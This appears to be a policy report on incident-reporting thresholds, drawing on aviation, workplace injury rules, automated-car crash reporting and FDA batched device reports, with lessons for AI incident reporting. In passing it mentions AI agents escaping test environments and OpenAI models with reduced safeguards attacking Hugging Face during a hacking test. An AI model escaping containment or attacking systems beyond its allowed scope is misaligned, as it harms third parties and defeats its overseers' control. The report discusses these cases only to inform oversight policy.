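The idea that small events are warnings of large ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this 1:29:300 ratio as a triangle and conclude that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base will also reduce the major injuries at the top.

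Heinrich's ratio has little support. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work, could not find the original data. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found a different ratio, with one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 events with no injury or damage.

Any such ratio also depends on what counts as a near miss. In the Washington data, one fatal collision followed 15,214 close approaches under the widest definition, or 85 under the narrowest vertical limit. Another airport could not use either number to predict how many near misses it would have before a crash.

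A more serious objection is that minor and fatal events often have different causes, so measures that prevent one may not prevent the other. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers after a tower overfilled with fuel. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken its low rate of personal injuries, such as falls, as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

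Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. There were too few fatal crashes for this to be strong evidence, and airlines that report openly may simply record more incidents. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rank companies by their number of reports.

The best evidence on the other side comes from British railways. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, events that caused damage, and events that injured or killed people. Only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between the groups. Near misses can therefore reveal the causes of disasters even if there is no fixed ratio between the number of each.

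These findings are compatible if people compare events of the same kind. A near collision on Route 4 is good evidence about collisions there but very weak evidence about engine fires. Similarly, people can learn how containment fails from AI agents escaping a test environment, but they would learn little about it from a thousand wrong chatbot answers.

### Mistaking luck for safety

Even a relevant near miss can mislead people. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked people to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some safety checks because of time pressure. Some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that only luck had kept a flaw from ruining it.

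The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure. Participants included NASA staff and students, so professional experience did not seem to prevent the mistake.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely storm that could destroy it. They all received the same odds of damage, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Knowing this made the same odds feel less dangerous, and this group was much more willing to drive.

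Outside the laboratory, people aren't told the odds, so surviving a near miss gives them some evidence that a risk is limited. If each of the 85 very close approaches at Washington had carried a 1 in 10 chance of collision, the chance of avoiding a crash every time would have been about 0.01%. At a 1 in 100 chance of collision, it would have been 43%. The safe record was therefore strong evidence against a 1 in 10 risk but almost none against a 1 in 100 risk, which at 2.2 such approaches a month would mean a collision about every four years.

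Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) suggest a remedy. People who were told only that they had escaped harm from earlier hazards tended to take fewer precautions. This effect weakened or reversed when they also learned how close they had come to disaster. The experiments mostly used hypothetical choices with little at stake, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in a real control tower. Still, a report that says only that no one was hurt probably encourages less caution than one that explains what prevented a collision.

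### Copying aviation for AI

Proposals for AI incident reporting have borrowed from aviation. Sean McGregor's 2020 paper introducing the AI Incident Database used aviation's shared records of failures as a model. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drew on aviation and other fields. They proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate serious incidents.

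NASA's system would add a body other than the regulator to receive reports and limited protection for those who file them. Both could encourage AI developers to disclose near misses that California's law mostly leaves out.

How well the protection would transfer to AI is debatable. It works for a pilot whose main worry is losing a licence, but an AI engineer may worry more about losing a job or revealing trade secrets, and a government promise not to fine anyone would not help with either. A company would also want protection from lawsuits, which could leave victims worse off.

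The requirement that a violation be inadvertent would also be hard to apply. OpenAI deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for a hacking test but did not intend them to attack Hugging Face. Protecting companies that report any unintended result could excuse reckless testing, but excluding every case in which they took a deliberate risk would discourage the most useful reports.

The comparison is also weak because investigators can measure the distance between two aircraft in feet, but have no equivalent unit for how close an AI agent came to causing a disaster. Location is less of a problem, because a database could group AI near misses by model or failed safeguard instead. Several companies might then discover that they all depended on the same weak safeguard.

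Quick notification may be the easiest feature to copy. A confidential warning could lead other developers to check their logs, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure, without any company having to go public first.

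## Workplace injuries and automated cars: what happened when the reporting line moved

A lower reporting trigger gives a regulator more information and more reports to deal with. The United States lowered its trigger for workplace injuries in 2015, Britain raised one of its workplace injury triggers in 2012, and the US raised some of its triggers for car crashes in 2025. Each change is a natural experiment, because people can compare reports from before and after it, provided they account for whatever else changed.

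### One hospital stay instead of three

Until the end of 2014, American employers had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about a non-fatal accident only if it put at least three workers in hospital. Since 1 January 2015, they have had to report within 24 hours any accident that causes even one hospitalisation, amputation or lost eye. They still have eight hours to report a death.

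The old reporting rule applied to each incident separately. If a machine put one worker in hospital in March, another in June and a third in September, the employer did not have to report any of the accidents. Michaels (2016), who led OSHA at the time, describes the result in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program*, writing that inspectors investigating a death too often found a history of serious injuries at the same workplace.

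In the first year of the new rule, employers reported 10,388 severe injuries, or about 28 a day. OSHA (2016) counted 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations among them. SafTEng's *Year One of OSHA’s Severe Injury Reporting Program* notes that the national total was higher, because these reports came only from states where OSHA itself enforces the rules.

In most cases, OSHA asked the employer to investigate the accident and propose a remedy, with guidance from a local OSHA expert, rather than inspecting the workplace itself. It calls this a Rapid Response Investigation. The method saves inspectors' time but relies on the employer's good faith. OSHA found that some employers did more than it required, while one manufacturer tried to hide a room of machinery from inspectors.

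The first-year count is a minimum, since some employers did not report. Small employers may not have known about the rule, and OSHA said it was looking for new ways to tell them. Others had little to lose by not reporting. According to Haynes Boone's *Looking Back at the First Year of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program*, the normal fine was at most $7,000, although one employer was fined $70,000 for wilfully failing to report. An employer with a 1 in 10 chance of getting caught would expect to lose at most $700 from the normal fine, which could easily be less than the cost of an inspection that found other violations.

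It is much harder to say whether the rule prevented injuries. OSHA's evaluation concluded that the rule was meeting the goals of helping the agency direct its resources and getting employers in dangerous industries to remove hazards. Neither result shows that injuries fell, and the agency was judging its own programme. The number of reports can't show this either, because it could rise if there were more injuries or if employers reported them more honestly. A better test would compare states that adopted the rule at different times, using a measure that the rule did not change, such as insurance claims by injured workers.

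### From three days off work to seven

Britain, by contrast, loosened its reporting rule on 6 April 2012. Employers there report injuries under regulations known as RIDDOR, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees. Before the change, they had to report an injury that kept someone from normal work for more than three consecutive days. The change raised this to more than seven days and extended the reporting deadline from 10 days to 15. Injuries listed separately as "major" stayed reportable however short the absence.

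Brightmine's *6 April* explains that both versions count consecutive days. A worker who takes five days off, comes back and then takes another five may therefore fall below the new threshold, despite missing ten days in all because of the injury.

In an announcement that WiredGov republished, HSE forecast that reports would fall by about 30%, or 30,000 a year, which implies roughly 100,000 a year beforehand. HSE chose seven days partly to cut paperwork and partly because British workers need a medical "fit note" for longer absences, so a professional would have assessed anyone whose injury was reportable.

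Employers still had to record every injury that caused more than three days off, for example in an accident book. This separates the duty to record an event from the duty to report it. HSE could look at the records when it investigated a company but would no longer receive them routinely, making it harder to spot the same minor injury at many companies.

A drop of 30% in reports after such a change is no evidence that work has become safer. The number of reports depends on two things:

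reports = injuries above the threshold × share that employers report

A survey can help separate them. Britain's Labour Force Survey asks workers themselves about injuries, so its results do not depend on whether an employer filed a report. Suppose that in one industry 1,000 workers a year have injuries that keep them off work for more than three days, and 700 of those are off for more than seven. Employers report half of the injuries they should, so the regulator receives 500 reports under the old rule. These are three possible results for the next year:

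| What changed | Injuries over seven days, from the survey | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | 700 | 50% | 350 |
| The threshold, and employers reported less | 700 | 40% | 280 |
| The threshold, and work became safer | 560 | 50% | 280 |

The last two rows have the same number of reports, and only the survey shows which is an improvement. But survey respondents forget or misjudge how long they were away from work, and a small sample could easily miss a change of a few per cent.

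Northern Ireland offers another comparison because, according to the British safety magazine SHP, it would keep the old rule until April 2013. If reports fell sharply in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland while the rules differed, the new threshold would be a much better explanation than a general improvement in safety. But Northern Ireland is small, so chance affects its numbers more.

The period for a clean comparison was also short. HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* lists three changes in the three years from 2011 and advises care when comparing years. The last change, in October 2013, substantially altered the regulations and affected many of the statistics. The seven-day threshold was therefore the most recent change for only 18 months.

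HSE also checked how far it could trust the information in employers' reports, including how long people were off work. It took a sample of non-fatal injuries reported in the first half of 2012 and asked the injured workers for their own accounts. This method can find mistakes in reports, but not injuries that employers never reported.

The research on employers' behaviour is more limited. HSE's *Research to explore the effect of post 'Common Sense, Common Safety' amendment* draws on telephone interviews with 40 employers. They thought the amendment focused reporting on more serious injuries and gave them more time to investigate, though some had concerns. The interviews help explain how companies adapted, but they can't show whether injuries rose or fell.

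### Crash reports for automated cars

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving cars with either of two kinds of automation. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must pay attention throughout.

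A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the reporting triggers and deadlines, effective 16 June 2025. Each row in this table covers only crashes that meet none of the conditions in the rows above it.

| Crash | Automated driving, old rule | Automated driving, new rule | Driver assistance, old rule | Driver assistance, new rule |
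|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Air bag opens | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | Not reportable |
| Damage over $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly | Monthly | Not reportable | Not reportable |
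| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | Monthly | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

These thresholds are low for AI law. A robotaxi that scrapes a parked car is reportable, and so is one that contributes to a crash between two other vehicles without touching either. A company must also report based on an allegation, before it has verified the facts. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for missing or false reports, far more than OSHA's fine in 2015.

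NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline partly because its staff often did not follow up for several days. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* adds that companies usually contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash anyway. Legislators who want AI incidents reported within a day or two should therefore ask whether anyone will be ready to act on the reports that quickly.

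### Higher thresholds and higher counts

The new order removed two groups of crashes from the reports: minor ones in which another vehicle hit an automated car, and driver-assistance crashes that counted as serious only because a vehicle needed towing.

The second group seems to be small. According to Carrier Management (2025), the Associated Press counted 1,040 driver-assistance crashes over 12 months, more than 800 of them in Teslas. NHTSA said 8% of reported crashes under the old rule had qualified only because of a tow. If that share applied to the same 12 months, about 83 crashes would have qualified only for that reason. But the towing column was mostly blank in the Tesla reports, so the true share could be higher.

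Counts then rose despite the higher thresholds. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) reports Tesla's highest monthly crash total, about a year after the change. For automated driving systems, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, although the new rule applied for about half of 2025.

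The number of reports probably rose after the threshold was raised because the cars drove much more. Waymo announced its 100 millionth autonomous mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026, so it drove as far in about seven months as in all the years before. This growth hides the effect of the new threshold, so a before-and-after count would suggest that raising it had produced more reports.

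### Noise or early warnings

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends the change by citing thousands of reports since 2021. The agency found "fender benders" less likely to lead to useful action than the crashes that must still be reported. It meant its rule for damage below $1,000 to exclude cases where another driver hit a stationary automated car.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, found that much of the older data was of little use for comparing automated cars with human drivers. IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the unique records it studied because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be milder than those people normally report to the police, which left about 17 of every 100 records.

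State officials who license drivers and vehicles see more value in the minor crashes. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that patterns of low-severity failures can be the first sign of a defect. An automated car that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a fault even if the other driver caused the collision. The association overstates what the new order removed. It says a reportable crash must both involve more than $1,000 of damage and have the automated car as the striking or only vehicle, but the order requires only one of these. Its main example is still right, since a minor crash in which another vehicle hits the automated car is no longer reportable.

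A researcher who compares automated cars with human drivers has to discard crashes that humans would not report, but an engineer looking for a software fault may learn a lot from five crashes that only scraped a bumper.

The case of Avride, which tests automated cars in Texas, partly supports both sides. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that began in May 2026 after 16 crashes. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow traffic and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. The investigation record mentions one minor injury, which did not need hospital treatment. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct their software.

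No single crash in that group looks like a reason for a federal investigation, but the pattern mattered, as the state officials would expect. In most of the crashes, the automated car seems to have hit something, so the new order would still require reports of them even with very little damage. Under the triggers for driver assistance, NHTSA might have received few or none of the 16 reports.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed 2,450 automated-driving crashes from 2021 to 2026 and compared those up to 2024 with police data on human drivers. In serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the automated car hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. Among human drivers, the two were equally common. This suggests that leaving out minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car removes a type that makes up an unusually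 large share of automated cars' crashes, mostly because these cars so rarely run into the car in front.

The same ratio could arise if automated cars braked too suddenly. Jang sees no sign of this in the data, but the evidence is ambiguous. Among cars hit from behind, 48% of the automated ones were still moving, compared with 35% of the human-driven ones. Either sudden braking or ordinary traffic conditions could explain the difference. If such a fault exists, NHTSA no longer receives reports of its mildest cases.

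The new test also depends on companies' accounts of who hit whom. Jang had an AI model classify crashes from the companies' written descriptions. In 26 of the crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of these. The descriptions seem to have biased the model towards the companies' point of view. Standard form fields, such as the damaged area of each car, are harder to slant.

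NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses, saying this would increase the burden on companies. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, so the dispute will probably return.

### A tow truck as a measure of harm

The choice of trigger can matter as much as its level. Jang found that the need for a tow, which the state officials' association calls a reliable sign of serious damage, works badly as a trigger for automated cars. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle needed a tow, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. Operators collect a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if a small knock has only disabled a sensor.

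Of the 2,450 crashes in Jang's data, 1,052 count as serious if the definition covers any crash with an injury, an air bag deployment or a towed vehicle. The number falls to 384 if a tow counts only when the other vehicle is towed. The remaining 668 qualified only because a company had its own car towed.

Privately owned cars with driver assistance usually have a human who can drive them away after a minor crash, so a tow is probably a better sign of damage for them than for robotaxis. Yet NHTSA dropped the towing trigger for these cars and kept it for robotaxis, where it is distorted. There is still good reason to keep some measure of damage for robotaxis, because about 52% of the driverless cars in Jang's data had no passengers when they crashed, and an injury trigger misses the harm that the same crash could have done to someone inside.

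### Why counts need miles

NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. It warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company may report more crashes than another simply because it has more cars on the road. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that comparing risks, unlike watching for incidents, requires a measure of exposure, such as miles.

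Waymo publishes some of its mileage, so it is possible to see how much difference this makes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimated miles for four cities. Dividing one by the other gives these rates:

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles, millions | Crashes per million miles |
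|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 |

San Francisco has the most crashes and Austin the fewest, but Austin has the highest rate. The ranking by rate is uncertain because the miles are estimates. They divide Waymo's recent driving among the cities by each city's share of all Waymo driving up to the end of 2025, which understates recent miles in any city where the service has grown faster than average. If Austin's cars drove 10.6 million miles instead of the estimated 7.3 million, its rate would be the same as San Francisco's.

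These rates also don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, because they include crashes too minor for most people to report. A fair comparison uses the same reporting threshold for both. Jang cites one by the insurance institute's researchers, which found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

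The institute wants NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system that was never meant to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is a fair defence of a system for finding defects in individual crashes, but a weaker one for finding patterns, because an investigator who sees crashes double needs to know whether driving doubled too. The same applies to AI models, where the number of conversations or agent tasks could replace mileage.

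### Crashes that companies do not notice

A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, which includes information from any source. A car that sends detailed data to its manufacturer after every crash will produce more reports than one that sends nothing, so Tesla's large share of the total may partly reflect that it receives better data than other companies.

Consumer Reports (2026) gives an example of the opposite problem. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another fatal crash, in Philadelphia, a month afterwards, when federal investigators called. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to send crash data.

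The consumer group wants companies that are technically able to detect crashes to be required to identify and report them. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from sources other than the car's data. But a broad definition does not help when a company has no information from any source. A lower severity threshold would not have helped with the Ford crashes either, since both were fatal. An AI developer that kept few logs would similarly have less to report.

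### Can a regulator cope with a low threshold?

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year under the new order, or 26 a day, close to OSHA's 28. It estimates that companies will spend two hours on each, for a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the old order. That is about a year's work for ten full-time employees, spread over some 110 companies. At NHTSA's estimate of $126.29 an hour, the reporting will cost the industry about $2.4 million a year. Some commenters disputed these estimates, but even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small for an industry of this size.

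NHTSA attributes 5,639 of the 12,111 hours saved to abolishing whole categories of paperwork, a change that did not require a higher severity threshold. It stopped asking for monthly reports from companies with no crashes, automatic updates with nothing new in them, and reports of the same crash from several companies. A regulator worried about the reporting burden can make such cuts first and lose very little information.

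OSHA's experience weakens the argument, also made about California's AI law, that a low reporting threshold would give an office too much to read. OSHA received ten thousand reports a year and chose not to investigate them all itself, but it could sort them and leave most of the work to employers. Britain was receiving roughly ten times as many when it raised its threshold, and it mainly cited employers' paperwork and better medical evidence, rather than an inability to handle the reports.

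These cases do not show that any volume of reports is manageable. Crash reports increase with miles driven. If automated cars drove ten times as far at the same crash rate, NHTSA's forecast of 5,425 automated-driving reports a year would rise to more than 54,000. AI services can grow even faster than car fleets. The insurance institute suggests a shorter reporting procedure for minor crashes, so that they are still reported but with less burden.

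## Medical devices: many small malfunctions reported in bulk

From 1997 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some medical device manufacturers report repeated, well-known problems in periodic batches instead of one at a time. This saved a lot of work, but the FDA kept the batches out of its public database, and surgeons who looked there for problems with surgical staplers found very few.

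### What manufacturers must report

A manufacturer has 30 days to report that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, it must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm "if the malfunction were to recur". The patient may be unharmed, so the law covers many near misses.

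The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) tells companies to presume that a malfunction will happen again. They must report it if the chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is "not remote." Suppose a heart monitor's alarm fails while a nurse is at the bedside. The next patient might be alone, so the failure is reportable. "Remote" has no numerical definition, so its meaning is open to dispute, but companies don't need to build an event tree as a nuclear regulator would. Event D, the harmless escape with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people, would probably be reportable under a rule like this.

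Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must report later cases of the same malfunction, even harmless ones. This duty lasts until two years pass without another death or serious injury, or until the manufacturer has good data showing that another is very unlikely.

The deadline shortens to five working days when a company learns, from a single event or a trend in its data, that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The main gap is user error. If a user's mistake was the only cause and it did no serious harm, the company only has to keep a record, although such mistakes often reflect poor design.

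The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Most concern malfunctions, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

### Batches of known problems

Before the programme began, about 15 reviewers received thousands of individual reports each month. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, remembered many of them as so similar that reading each one was "mind-numbing". According to Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, he said he had proposed letting manufacturers send spreadsheets instead, so that reviewers could quickly look for new problems or spikes in old ones.

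The programme was called alternative summary reporting. Under the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000), each event took up one line of a quarterly spreadsheet. The line gave the device model, the date the company learned of the event, the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), and codes for the problem and the company's findings. Companies did not have to include a description of what happened or a lot number, which identifies the production run.

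Some events still needed individual reports:

- deaths, except those involving mechanical heart valves
- fires and explosions
- several serious injuries from one failure
- events that the manufacturer considered unusual

In *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, counts 108 exemptions over the life of the programme. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million events through the programme since 2016. In 2014 they had reported 431,000 batched events, roughly one for every two device records in the public database for that year, which has about 864,000.

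Few outsiders knew about the programme, and even Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of it. The FDA had published the list of exempted devices when the programme started, but declined to give the reporters a complete list.

The FDA also let companies combine injuries alleged in lawsuits into one report. One manufacturer of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, filed a single "injury" report with a spreadsheet of 1,175 patients attached, so anyone counting public reports would have counted one injury. Another exemption covered deaths recorded in medical registries, and one filing contained 347 deaths.

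### What surgeons could see about staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it with staples. If it cuts a major blood vessel but fails to seal it, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a stapler lock up during an appendix operation and found nothing about the problem in the FDA's public database. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

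| Reports | Public database | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| Staplers, injuries and malfunctions, 2016 | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Staplers and staples, all reports, 2011 to 2018 | About 54,000 | More than 56,000 |

The 2016 figures, with over 100 batched reports for every public one, exaggerate how much was missing, because the FDA files staplers and staples under separate product codes and manufacturers reported many stapler problems under staples. The longer comparison, from Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, includes both codes. A surgeon who knew to search for both would have found tens of thousands of reports, but only about half the total.

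The missing half also made malfunctions look much rarer in the public data than they were, and made each one look almost three times as deadly. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019) counts 366 deaths and over 32,000 malfunctions in individual reports from January 2011 to March 2018, or about 87 malfunctions per death. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*, which includes the bulk reports and covers a slightly longer period, gives 412 deaths and 98,404 malfunctions, or about 239 per death.

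Comparisons between companies were unreliable too. Medtronic, the market leader, used exemptions for staplers until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it had not used them. If their staplers had been equally reliable, Ethicon's would have looked worse in public. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said that sales representatives could print out only the public reports and ignore the rest. Medtronic's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption ended, more because of the change in reporting than any change in the staples.

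Surgeons did not know about the malfunctions because the reports were secret, but the FDA had all of them and was still slow to act. In 2004, one of its officials, Lori Brown, published an article that described more than 5,100 batched stapler reports from the programme's first 28 months and called the number of deaths a reason for concern. Staplers stayed in the lowest-risk class, which also included tongue depressors, for another 17 years.

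### What the FDA changed

The FDA wrote to doctors about stapler safety in March 2019, the day after the first Kaiser Health News story, and proposed stricter regulation in April. In June it ended alternative summary reporting, revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and published the old data. Kaiser Health News says the release contained 5.7 million reports, while ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, says it contained more than six million. ICIJ had already shown that summary reports concealed thousands of apparent breast implant injuries, and later FDA disclosures raised that number to more than 350,000.

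The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) moved staplers for internal use into a higher-risk class. Manufacturers now need FDA review before selling a new model, and must test how well it forms staples and whether surgeons can use it correctly. The agency's outside advisers had unanimously backed the change.

The FDA did not give up batching. Its *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, which began in 2018, differs from the old one in several ways:

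| | Old programme | New programme |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | Allowed in batches | Individual reports only |
| Public access | None at first, then quarterly totals from 2017 | Summaries in the public database |
| Who can take part | Companies with an exemption | Any manufacturer of an eligible type of device |
| Format | One line per event | One summary, with a total, for each combination of brand, model and problem |

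Outsiders can rely on the new programme much more safely, but it is also much larger. It opened with more than 5,600 eligible device types, compared with about 100 devices under the old exemptions. Michael Carome of the advocacy group Public Citizen saw the spread of such exceptions as a retreat from giving researchers and patients crucial information.

### Finding a signal in small reports

No single report of a jammed stapler shows that one model is worse than the others. Safety analysts often look instead for a problem that makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. Here is an invented example:

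| | Reports of bleeding | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapler X | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| All other staplers | 170 | 1,530 | 1,700 |

Bleeding accounts for 30% of the reports about stapler X (90 of 300) and 10% of those about other staplers (170 of 1,700). The proportional reporting ratio is 30% ÷ 10% = 3. As a rule of thumb, drug safety analysts commonly treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal worth investigating, provided there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation.

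The ratio can't show how often stapler X causes bleeding, because the table doesn't include the number of operations. These two possibilities both fit it:

| Uses of stapler X | Uses of other staplers | Bleeding reports per million uses, X | Bleeding reports per million uses, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 million | 900 | 170 |
| 3 million | 1 million | 30 | 170 |

In the first case, surgeons report bleeding with stapler X about five times as often per use as with its rivals. In the second, they report it less than a fifth as often, and bleeding stands out only because the stapler has so few other problems. These are still rates of reports, and people may report problems with one brand more readily than with another. Dai and colleagues' test for AI harms avoids part of this problem because it starts from each group's share of users.

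Hidden batches can raise or lower the ratio that outsiders calculate, while the FDA, which has all the reports, would still calculate 3. If the manufacturer batches 80 of the 90 bleeding reports as a known problem, outsiders see 10 out of 220, and the ratio falls to about 0.45. If it instead batches 180 of the other reports, they see 90 out of 120, and the ratio rises to 7.5.

To estimate how often staplers fail, the FDA had to use 30 clinical studies in which researchers knew how many patients they had treated. Malfunctions affected between 0% and 19.2% of patients, with a median of 1.8%, and about three-quarters of the malfunctions had no major consequences. Some commenters on the reclassification similarly argued that the FDA should weigh the number of harmful events against the large number of operations.

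### The case for batching, and its limits

Shuren defends the old programme by saying that it covered well-known risks, many already on product labels, and left staff free to look for new ones. Reviewing the 481,000 events batched in 2017 at five minutes each would have taken about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people.

Manufacturers add that batching prevents double counting. Abbott, which makes the MitraClip heart device, said that the registry it relied on had removed patients' identities, so Abbott could not tell whether it had already reported a case. Edwards Lifesciences also said that its summaries of deaths among patients with its heart valve guarded against duplicates.

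These are good arguments for batching reports but weak ones for keeping them secret, because publishing a spreadsheet doesn't give reviewers more to read. Doctors might misinterpret raw counts if they don't know how often surgeons use a device, but the individual reports that the FDA has published for decades carry the same risk.

Deciding what counts as a known problem is harder. The FDA chose which devices and types of event each exemption covered, but manufacturers judged whether a particular event was unusual enough to report separately. They could also enter a code to say that the problem was already known and that they would not evaluate the device.

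Suppose a model of surgical stapler has jammed for years because surgeons use it on tissue that is too thick. Then a faulty spring in one production run starts causing jams too. The manufacturer could code both kinds of jam as the same known problem. Without lot numbers, the FDA would see only a rise in the quarterly total, if the run was large enough to cause one. The agency could ask for full reports, but it would first need a reason to suspect a new problem.

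The new programme requires individual reports for new types of malfunction, according to Hogan Lovells' *CDRH Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018), but the manufacturer still has to recognise that a malfunction is new. When commenters objected that the FDA had not formally defined "similar device" or "similar complaint", the agency disputed the criticism, RAPS reported. AI developers would have much the same difficulty if they reported minor agent escapes in bulk, since two escapes with quite different causes can look identical in a summary.

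## Behaviour just below a line, and rules against splitting

Device manufacturers often judged for themselves whether a malfunction was new or already known, which determined how they reported it. Companies similarly judge the size of an event when a rule applies only above a threshold. If crossing the threshold greatly increases their duties or penalties, they have a reason to keep the measured amount just below it.

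### When it pays to stay below a threshold

People above a threshold T face an extra burden B, and moving from the true amount to just below T imposes a burden c. Moving is worthwhile whenever c < B. Because c usually grows with the distance, people slightly above T are the most likely to move.

Suppose a pig farm earns $20 a year per animal, and any farm with 2,500 or more animals needs a permit that costs $6,000 a year.

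| Animals | Profit before permit | Permit | Profit after permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | $49,980 | None | $49,980 |
| 2,600 | $52,000 | $6,000 | $46,000 |
| 2,799 | $55,980 | $6,000 | $49,980 |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 | $54,000 |

A farmer who would otherwise keep 2,600 animals earns $3,980 more by keeping 2,499. A farm with a permit earns more than one just below the threshold only if it has at least 2,800 animals. Sneeringer and Key, two economists at the US Department of Agriculture, call the range in between an "unprofitable zone" in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (2010). They expect farmers to avoid it by staying small or growing well past it.

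A farmer could also break the rule. In Sneeringer and Key's model, the burden is whichever is smaller, the cost of complying or the expected fine:

B = min(cost of complying, chance of detection × fine)

If inspectors catch one offender in ten each year and the fine is $20,000, breaking the rule costs an average of $2,000 a year. That is less than the permit costs, so the unprofitable zone shrinks from about 300 animals to about 100. A lack of bunching can therefore mean that a rule is cheap to follow, or that hardly anyone enforces it.

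### How researchers estimate bunching

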